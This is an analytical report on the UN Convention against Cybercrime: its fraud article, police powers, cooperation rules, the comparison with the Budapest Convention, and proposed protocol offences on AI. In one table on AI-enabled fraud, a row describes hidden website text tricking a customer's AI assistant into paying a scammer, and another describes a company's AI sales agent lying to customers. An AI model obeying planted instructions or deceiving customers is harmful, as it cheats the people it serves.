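
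Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified the convention. All three opted out of Article 63, which would let another party take a dispute over the treaty to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying that these articles contradict Islamic law. The Dutch database records no objection from any other state.

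The treaty does not forbid reservations, so a government could try to use one to exempt itself from the human rights articles. General treaty law bars reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, but other states would have to object. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza, but has not yet disclosed their scope.

The United States joined the consensus in 2024, but the Biden administration warned that it was unlikely to sign until it saw signatories apply real human rights protections. When the treaty opened for signature, the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty", according to Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025). Staying out probably hinders American police little, because they already have the Budapest Convention and many bilateral treaties, and American companies hold much of the data that other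 countries' police want. Joining would oblige the United States to answer requests from Russia and Iran for that data, if those countries ratify.

### Fraud by deception

The final text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) has 68 articles. Each party must criminalize a list of acts under its own law, including hacking, online fraud and money laundering. None of the listed offences concerns false news, insult or criticism of a government.

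Article 13 defines three forms of fraud. The first two involve tampering with data or a computer system. The third is causing someone to lose property through any "deception as to factual circumstances" made through a computer system, with the dishonest aim of gaining money. This fits romance-baiting, in which scammers don't break into any system and victims send the money themselves. The Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty* sets the text beside that of the Budapest Convention, which has only the two tampering forms, so romance-baiting fits the older treaty awkwardly.

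The treaty does not mention AI, and it does not need to, because a cloned voice on a phone call is a deception through a computer system whoever or whatever produced it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) make the same point about the treaty as a whole in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

The treaty does not prohibit states from punishing trafficked workers for scams they were forced to run. It requires states to help the victims of its offences, which means the people who lost money. The trafficked workers would have to rely on trafficking law for protection.

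### The powers police must have

Article 23 requires each state to give its police powers to investigate the treaty's own offences and other crimes committed with a computer, and to collect electronic evidence of "any criminal offence". The last category covers nearly every crime, because most crimes now leave some trace on a phone. Police could use these powers to investigate a burglary or, in a country that punishes it, an insult to the president.

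Some of the powers are fairly ordinary. Police must be able to order a company to keep specified data for up to 90 days (Article 25) and to hand data over (Article 27). The three powers that worry critics most come next:

- **Compelled help.** Article 28 lets police order anyone who knows how a system works, or how its data is protected, to provide the information they need for a search, "as is reasonable". Police raiding a scam centre could demand a server password from its administrator. They could also order a software engineer to explain how to get past a company's security.
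- **Live collection of traffic data.** Article 29 covers records of who is communicating with whom, when and for how long, as it happens.
- **Interception.** Article 30 covers the content of messages and calls. It applies only to serious offences, but each state decides which offences those are.

Under Articles 29 and 30, a company has to help with surveillance only "within its existing technical capability". WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, so the treaty would not require it to build a way to do so. A state may still demand that under its own law, because Article 59 permits stricter measures. The company must also keep the surveillance secret, and the treaty sets no end date for the secrecy and never requires anyone to tell the person who was monitored afterwards.

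Article 24 requires each state to subject these powers to conditions in its own law that protect human rights and respect proportionality. Depending on the power, these must include safeguards such as review by a judge or other independent body, a remedy for people whose rights the police violate, and limits on scope and duration. This is a real obligation, but it has two weaknesses. First, it refers to each state's existing duties under human rights law, and China, which never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has fewer of those than Germany. Second, it lets each state's domestic law determine which safeguards are "appropriate". It requires only domestic review, so a state whose courts obey the government can formally comply without providing independent review in practice.

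### When states must help each other

Article 35 requires states to cooperate on the treaty's own offences and to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves a computer. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* describes the treaty as the first global framework for sharing such evidence.

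The UN's treaty on organised crime uses the same four-year threshold, but it also requires that the case involve an organised criminal group and more than one country. The cybercrime treaty drops both conditions for sharing evidence, so it covers a lone blogger as well as a scam gang if the offence carries a long enough sentence.

Article 40 governs mutual legal assistance. States must give each other the "widest measure" of it, and a state that refuses must give reasons. It can refuse in these situations:

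- The act is not a crime under its own law.
- Helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.
- Its own law would forbid its police to do the same thing in a similar domestic case.
- It has substantial grounds to believe that the other state wants to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or a similar reason.

These grounds for refusal apply only between states that have no other treaty on legal assistance, unless they agree otherwise. Where an older treaty exists, its grounds apply, and they may be narrower or wider. Under Article 36, no state has to transfer personal data if its data protection law forbids it, which gives EU members in particular a further reason to refuse.

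Extradition under Article 37 is narrower, covering only the treaty's own offences and only acts that both states punish. States that extradite only under a treaty may use this one, which could help where no extradition treaty exists. Azerbaijan has declared that it will do so, and Viet Nam will do so with states that do the same. The requested state's own conditions still apply. The article does not mention torture or the death penalty, but a country that refuses extradition on those grounds can continue to do so.

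### How it differs from the Budapest Convention

Much of the UN convention's text on police powers comes almost word for word from the Budapest Convention. The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026, after Papua New Guinea joined in May, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
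|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Council of Europe members, and others by invitation | Any state |
| Online fraud | Tampering with data or systems | The same, plus deceiving people |
| Police powers at home | Electronic evidence of any offence | Electronic evidence of any offence |
| Evidence shared between states | Any offence | Treaty offences and serious crimes |
| Political offences | A named ground for refusal | Not named, but no duty to assist persecution |
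| Human rights standard | Names the European Convention and the international covenant | Each state's own obligations |
| Opening data abroad with consent | Allowed | No equivalent |

The wording of the UN treaty is not clearly more intrusive than that of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty covers fewer offences when states share evidence, and its safeguards include a right to an effective remedy, which the Budapest list omits. But the Budapest Convention gives stronger protection in political cases. Its Article 27 lets a state refuse a request simply because it considers the offence political, whereas under the UN treaty the state would have to cite persecution or its own essential interests.

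The larger difference is who can join. The parties to the Budapest Convention can keep a government out, although their standards are not very high, since they have admitted Azerbaijan and Nigeria. The UN convention is open to every state, so its parties cannot keep out North Korea.

### A scammer and a blogger

Suppose states A and B have both ratified the UN treaty and have no other treaty on legal assistance. The accounts that interest state A are held by a company in B. Police in A first ask about a scammer who stole from people in A, then about a blogger who lives in B and has criticised A's president. State A punishes false news with up to five years in prison, while B does not punish it.

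| A's request | Scammer | Blogger |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the data | B must, with narrow exceptions | B must, with narrow exceptions, unless it has reserved the right to refuse |
| Hand over stored data | B must, unless a ground for refusal applies | B may, but may refuse because false news is no crime in B |
| Collect data live | B must try, as far as its law allows | B may refuse for the same reason |
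| Hand over the person | B must treat fraud as extraditable, under its own conditions | The treaty creates no duty |

The treaty would help with the request about the scammer. State A's police call state B's contact point, which must be available at all hours. B then orders the company to keep the data for at least 60 days, so the logs will still exist when the formal request arrives. A sends that request with a summary of the facts. Because Article 13 obliges both states to punish fraud by deception, B cannot object that the act is legal there. Before refusing on another ground, B must consult A, and if it still refuses, it must give its reasons.

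The blogger's case starts the same way, because the five-year penalty for false news exceeds the four-year threshold for a serious crime. Under Article 42, B cannot require that the act be a crime in both states before it preserves data. The only exception is if B has made a reservation, a formal statement that it may refuse to preserve data when it expects to refuse disclosure later. None of the three states that have ratified has recorded one. Without a reservation, B can refuse only if it finds that the request threatens its essential interests, that its law would bar the same step in a similar case, or that A is persecuting the blogger.

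B can preserve the data and still refuse to disclose it at the next stage. But if B finds, while preserving records of a communication, that a company in a third member state also carried it, Article 43 requires B to tell A quickly which company that was and what route the message took. B cannot refuse on the ground that false news is legal in B. A may therefore learn which foreign email or VPN company the blogger uses before B has ruled on the main request.

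When A asks for the stored messages, B may refuse outright, but the refusal clauses are weak because they don't require it to. Articles 6 and 24 do require B to respect its human rights obligations, so if B has ratified the international covenant, it should refuse. B's courts can review a decision to help only if someone challenges it, and the blogger will probably never find out, since A can ask B to keep the request confidential.

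Small changes to the facts would make the blogger's position worse:

- If B also punished false news, the easiest ground for refusal would disappear. This is the most worrying combination, because governments with similar speech laws have the least reason to refuse each other.
- If A charged the blogger with fraud, for instance for misleading readers who had donated money, the treaty's extradition article would apply as well.
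- If the company did business in A, A could skip B entirely for some data. Article 27 lets A order any provider offering services in its territory to hand over a subscriber's name, address, phone number and payment details. A could enforce this against a company with staff or assets there, and for any offence, however minor.

A three-year maximum, like Pakistan's, would put the false-news offence outside the treaty's rules on cooperation, but A's parliament could bring it back in by raising the maximum to four years. The four-year test uses long sentences as a sign of grave crimes, but governments that fear criticism set long sentences for criticism too.

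### Which objections the text supports

Rights groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, object mainly that the treaty reaches far beyond cybercrime. They are right, because Article 23 extends police powers to any offence, and Article 35 extends cooperation to serious crimes as each state defines them. Supporters can reply that police also need phone records to solve kidnappings and murders. That is true and justifies a broad list of crimes, but not the inclusion of offences that consist only of speech, which the drafters could have excluded in a sentence.

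The groups also say the safeguards are too weak. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which ran the secretariat for the talks, replies that the treaty has provisions to protect human rights. The EU's governments made a similar argument before signing. They rely largely on Article 6, under which nothing in the treaty permits "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms".

Article 6 gives a willing court or ministry a good reason to refuse a bad request, and the 23 states that voted to delete it evidently thought it mattered. But the treaty provides no effective way to enforce it. The treaty creates no independent monitor or individual complaints procedure, and it allows but does not require its members to set up a review mechanism. A state could in theory sue another over a breach, but not if the offender has opted out of Article 63, as every state that has ratified so far has done. The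 safeguards will work in the countries that need them least, those that already have independent courts.

Security researchers fear prosecution for probing systems in order to report their flaws. Article 7 requires states to punish access "without right" and lets them decide whether to require a dishonest motive. Azerbaijan has chosen to require one, but other states need not. The UN office says that the treaty promotes legitimate research, but the treaty mentions researchers only in Article 53, in a list of preventive measures that states "may" adopt. The exception for authorised testing in Article 11 covers the possession and sale of hacking tools, and would not obviously help someone who found a flaw without permission. The researchers are therefore right about the text, although members of the Budapest Convention have operated with the same gap for over 20 years.

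Companies have been just as critical. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that includes Meta, called the agreement a "surveillance treaty". This is partly fair, because the secrecy rules have no time limit and a company can challenge an order it considers abusive only in the local courts. In some countries, an employee could be ordered to reveal how the company protects its data, and the treaty's limit to what is "reasonable" may offer little protection.

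But the label is also an exaggeration. Article 5 forbids any state to exercise police powers on another's territory, and the treaty does not require companies to weaken encryption. Russia and China can already intercept messages at home without a treaty. The new risk comes from requests between governments. A government that wants to help another pursue a critic can already do so informally, much as Cambodia handed over Chen Zhi without citing a treaty, but the UN treaty would make such help more routine and give it a respectable legal basis.

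### Signing or staying out

Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge their country to ratify a text it helped to write before criminal networks outpace the law. Their argument is strongest in Southeast Asia, where Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Viet Nam are outside the Budapest Convention but have signed the UN treaty. A common duty to punish deception and preserve evidence would be a real improvement there, at least when officials want to use it.

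The UN Convention against Cybercrime lets a state refuse a request for help by citing its "essential interests". Norway could use this clause to protect a blogger, and Cambodia could use it to protect a senator who owns a scam compound. Cambodia would have to give a reason, and the requesting state could publicise it, but the treaty cannot make a government investigate its own allies. It also cannot help much with data held by American companies while the United States stays out. Police who want a scammer's or a blogger's Facebook records will go on using older treaties, and American law will usually protect the blogger better than the Convention's Article 24 would.

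Joining seems defensible for a democracy with independent courts if it makes the reservation on preserving data, requires by law that requests based on speech offences be refused rather than deciding case by case, and publishes how many requests it receives and refuses, by country. People in its territory would then lose little. Exiles are at greater risk when they live in countries whose governments want good relations with the state pursuing them, and a cautious ratification by Norway does not directly help them.

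It may help them indirectly, through the Conference of the States Parties, the body of member states that will oversee the treaty. The Conference must first meet within a year of the treaty taking effect, and it will decide whether to review how members behave. Once the treaty has 60 members, the Conference could also adopt protocols adding new offences. States that have signed but not ratified will have no vote.

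In January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules for how civil society groups may take part, Anjum and Abdalla report, and later talks have been largely closed to those groups. Some proposals would restrict what observers can say about the situation in a particular country. Under such a rule, a rights group could tell the Conference that some states misuse requests for evidence, but might not be able to name them.

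## The proposed protocol on AI and other new offences

Russia failed to get most of its preferred offences into the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but it got a promise of further talks. In a mid-2024 statement to the drafting committee, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft left out "the most dangerous types of crimes", starting with terrorism and extremism, and asked for an additional protocol, which is a supplementary treaty that only members of the main one can join.

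The General Assembly agreed to this when it adopted the convention that December. It told the committee to negotiate a draft protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate", according to UNODC's website. Russia treats this as an instruction to add offences, while other governments can point to "as appropriate" and argue that no new offences are appropriate. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) argues that Russia is winning on procedure. The mandate is a good example because it makes governments return to the offences they dropped in 2024.

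### The deadlock over civil society

The committee also has to write the rules for the Conference of the States Parties, the body that would adopt any protocol. Delegates from 121 member states met in Vienna in late January 2026 to write them, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. They failed because they could not agree on how much campaign groups, companies and academics may take part.

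Ian Tennant, who followed the talks for GI-TOC, describes the two camps. The EU, Japan, Colombia and others wanted automatic access for groups that already have consultative status at the UN. Russia and the African Group, for which Egypt spoke, wanted to vet groups strictly, keep outsiders out of the Conference's working groups, and limit what outsiders could say, particularly in criticism of governments.

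On the last day the chair, Brazilian ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, offered a compromise under which plenary meetings would normally be public and the text would leave open whether working group meetings were too. Egypt rejected it, and Saboia closed the item.

Governments will carry the treaty's obligations and should make its decisions, as the restrictive camp argues, but they can let outside groups speak without giving them a vote. Tennant says the review system of the UN's organised crime treaty is failing partly because the treaty closes its working groups to outsiders. His organisation would benefit from open rules, but his argument seems right for the cybercrime treaty because it has no independent monitor. If a state used that treaty to pursue a journalist, outside groups would be the most likely to report it.

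Saboia told delegates that talks on the protocol might have to wait another year or more while they settled the rules. The secretariat has nevertheless collected written proposals, and a Russian foreign ministry official expects negotiations to start in January, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The next session runs from 18 to 29 January 2027 in Vienna, and Meduza reports a second ten-day session in New York in 2028. The unfinished rules could take up much of the January session.

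Civil society groups can attend that session, but those without consultative status must apply and any state may object, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. The United Nations will not write visa support letters for them, which will mainly hinder groups from countries whose citizens need a visa for Austria. Many of those countries have harsh speech laws.

### What China and Russia want to add

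Anjum and Abdalla compare governments' 2026 submissions. China's covers terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property. It would also criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them.

Russia's draft is longer and covers extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content, inducement to suicide, misuse of personal data and the criminal use of AI. It would also give police more powers to conduct electronic surveillance and work undercover online. A general clause would keep other intentional unlawful acts criminal when they are committed through computer systems and cause substantial harm.

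That clause might do little if it only confirmed states' existing power to punish other acts at home. It would be dangerous if those acts counted as protocol offences on which other members had to cooperate. "Substantial harm" could then include harm to a government's reputation. Meduza suggests that Russia could use a protocol against people who back the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Alexei Navalny founded, or who call for sanctions on Russia.

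Article 4 of the convention already covers several of the proposed offences. It requires members to punish crimes under other UN treaties they have joined when people commit them through computer systems. For most countries, these crimes include drug trafficking, human trafficking, gun smuggling and the financing of terrorism. Russia's proposal would mainly add extremism, public disorder and the "rehabilitation of Nazism", and governments have no agreed definition of any of these.

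Fraud has played little part in Russia's public case for the protocol. At the Security Council in August, its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, presented the protocol as a way to stop terrorists from using new technology, according to RAPSI. In November the foreign ministry official Grigory Lukyantsev warned that people could manipulate search engines and chatbots to steer public opinion. The protocol's AI offence could reflect this concern about what citizens read.

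### The governments that want less

Other governments disagree about whether to have a protocol. The United States says the talks are premature because the convention is untested and not in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The United States wants the committee to decide whether a protocol is needed before discussing its contents. Brazil supports the talks but opposes offences that lack broad agreement, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Brazil has also raised the issue of online violence against women and children.

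The remaining positions, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, are tests that a new offence would have to pass:

- **The EU** wants evidence of a gap first, then narrow, clearly defined offences specific to cybercrime.
- **Britain** asks whether the convention is insufficient and, if so, whether other international agreements also leave the gap open.
- **Norway** opposes an offence if computers do not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act, or if existing treaties already cover it.
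- **New Zealand** says that a new technology or threat does not by itself justify new treaty obligations.

AI-enabled fraud could meet the scale part of Norway's test, since AI lets the same staff talk to many more victims. Whether it meets the rest depends on what the existing treaty does not cover.

### Is there AI-enabled fraud that the treaty misses?

Here is how Article 13, the convention's fraud article, and its neighbours would apply to six cases.

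| Case | Provision that applies | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades a father to send money | Article 13, deception | Yes |
| A chatbot runs a romance scam with no human staff | Article 13, because the gang that set it up intends the fraud | Yes |
| An AI-generated face passes a bank's automatic check, and the gang empties the account | Article 13, tampering with data | Yes |
| Hidden text on a website tricks a customer's AI assistant into paying a scammer | Article 13, tampering with data or a system | Yes |
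| A programmer sells face-swapping software made for scammers | Article 19, if the seller knowingly helps a fraud | Partly |
| A company's AI sales agent lies to customers, though nobody intended it to | None | No |

Article 11 bans the sale of tools made for hacking but not of tools made for fraud, so a prosecutor would have to tie the software seller to a particular scam. Prosecutors would face the same problem with people who sell copies of fake trading websites, which need no AI. Governments could close this gap by adding fraud to the offences listed in Article 11, without mentioning AI.

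The lying sales agent is the only case in the table that the treaty fails to cover because of AI. Article 13 requires a person with a dishonest aim, and nobody in this case has one. The Chinese and Russian proposals would not cover it either, because they also target intentional acts. The company's customers would have to rely on consumer law, which seems appropriate for a fault that nobody intended. If the managers found out and kept the agent running because the lies were profitable, they would have a dishonest aim and Article 13 could apply.

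So using AI does not seem to take any deliberate fraud outside the treaty. The case for an AI offence is stronger outside fraud. Article 16 covers intimate images shared without consent, but only if they were private when they were recorded. A fabricated nude was never recorded, so the article probably excludes many sexual deepfakes. An offence that covered them would fit Brazil's concern about violence against women.

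### China's wording and two videos

Suppose a gang buys a Facebook advertisement with an AI-generated video of a finance minister recommending a fake trading platform. The gang intends to spread the video, which is false and made with AI, so the Chinese offence applies as soon as the ad appears. This is an advantage over Article 13, which applies only when someone loses money. The convention also allows states to punish attempted fraud but doesn't require it.

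The liability clause could also reach Meta, since a prosecutor could use its internal documents on scam ads to argue that it should have known about the scams. Under the existing treaty, the prosecutor would need to show that Meta intentionally took part in them.

But "should have known" is a low bar for a crime. A small payment company that could face prosecution over one customer would have good reason to drop every customer who looks risky. Singapore and Australia put pressure on platforms through specific duties and fines, which seem better suited to carelessness. The offence also depends on the wrong fact. If the gang hired an actor who looked like the minister, the offence would not apply, although victims would lose just as much.

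Now suppose a comedian posts an AI-generated video in which the same minister sings about spending the pension fund on a yacht. This video is also false, made with AI and spread intentionally. The offence, as Anjum and Abdalla describe it, does not require intent to deceive, a financial motive or harm. Unless the final wording adds one of these, the comedian commits the same offence as the gang. A good judge might decide that an obvious joke is not "information", but a comedian in a country without independent judges could not count on that. Facebook would also have a reason to delete the video, since it could be liable for hosting it.

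Drafters could protect the comedian by requiring dishonest intent to gain money. The offence would then be close to Article 13, but would also cover ads that have not yet fooled anyone. They could instead require intent to deceive and a risk of serious harm, which would cover a fake video of an official announcing that a dam has burst. That offence would be more reasonable, but a false written warning could cause the same panic, so there is no obvious reason to limit it to AI.

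China's interest in this offence also predates the current concern about AI. It proposed a crime of "dissemination of false information" during the talks on the main treaty, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'*. AI has probably strengthened China's argument for the offence.

### What each state stands to gain

China would gain most in gambling cases. Online gambling is legal in many countries, so China's extradition requests can fail the dual criminality test. The protocol would remove that obstacle between its members, which would help in cases like that of Liu Ren, whom Cambodia extradited in June. Making service providers liable would also match China's plans at home. CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* describes a draft that would let China freeze the assets of people abroad who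 assist cybercrime. Human Rights Watch (2026) objects that the same draft would make companies help police decrypt data for broad purposes.

Russia already has extradition arrangements with most of its neighbours, so it would gain from the protocol mainly in countries further away. The convention already lets members share evidence of extremism where it counts as a serious crime, but its rules on extradition and on confiscating criminal proceeds cover only the offences it defines. If the protocol treated extremism as one of those offences, as the protocols to the UN's organised crime treaty do with the offences they add, both sets of rules would apply. A Russian exile in a country that joined the protocol would then be at greater risk, though the host government could still refuse to extradite.

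Brazil could get protection for victims of online abuse without accepting the speech offences. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand would gain mostly by keeping the treaty narrow, because their courts would otherwise spend time refusing requests about speech. The United States would gain from delay, since American companies hold much of the evidence that other members would request. It has a vice-chair on the committee but will have no vote in the Conference unless it joins the convention.

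### The votes a protocol would need

A protocol needs approval from the committee and then the Conference. The committee is open to every UN member and aims for consensus, but when it drafted the main treaty it could also decide by a two-thirds majority. With the same turnout as the 2024 vote on the human rights clause, which Russia's side lost by 102 to 23, a two-thirds majority would take 84 votes. That vote was on a different question, but Russia would need far more support than it had then.

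The Conference has stricter conditions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, 60 states must submit a protocol, but under the draft treaty text published by the Cyber Policy Portal, the convention must first have 60 members. It has three, and even if states ratified ten times as fast as they have so far, it would not reach 60 until about the end of 2028.

The Conference must then try for consensus, and if that fails it can adopt the protocol by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 60 members all voting, 40 could adopt it and 21 could block it. Propp counts two-thirds of the EU's members, or about 18 states, among the signatories. With Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia, they would have 22 votes, enough to block a protocol if all of them ratified and voted against it. If all 96 signatories joined and voted, blocking would take 33.

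A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Norway could stay out and keep its law unchanged. But Norway would have to ratify the convention before it could vote against an extremism offence, and neither Norway nor any EU member has ratified it.
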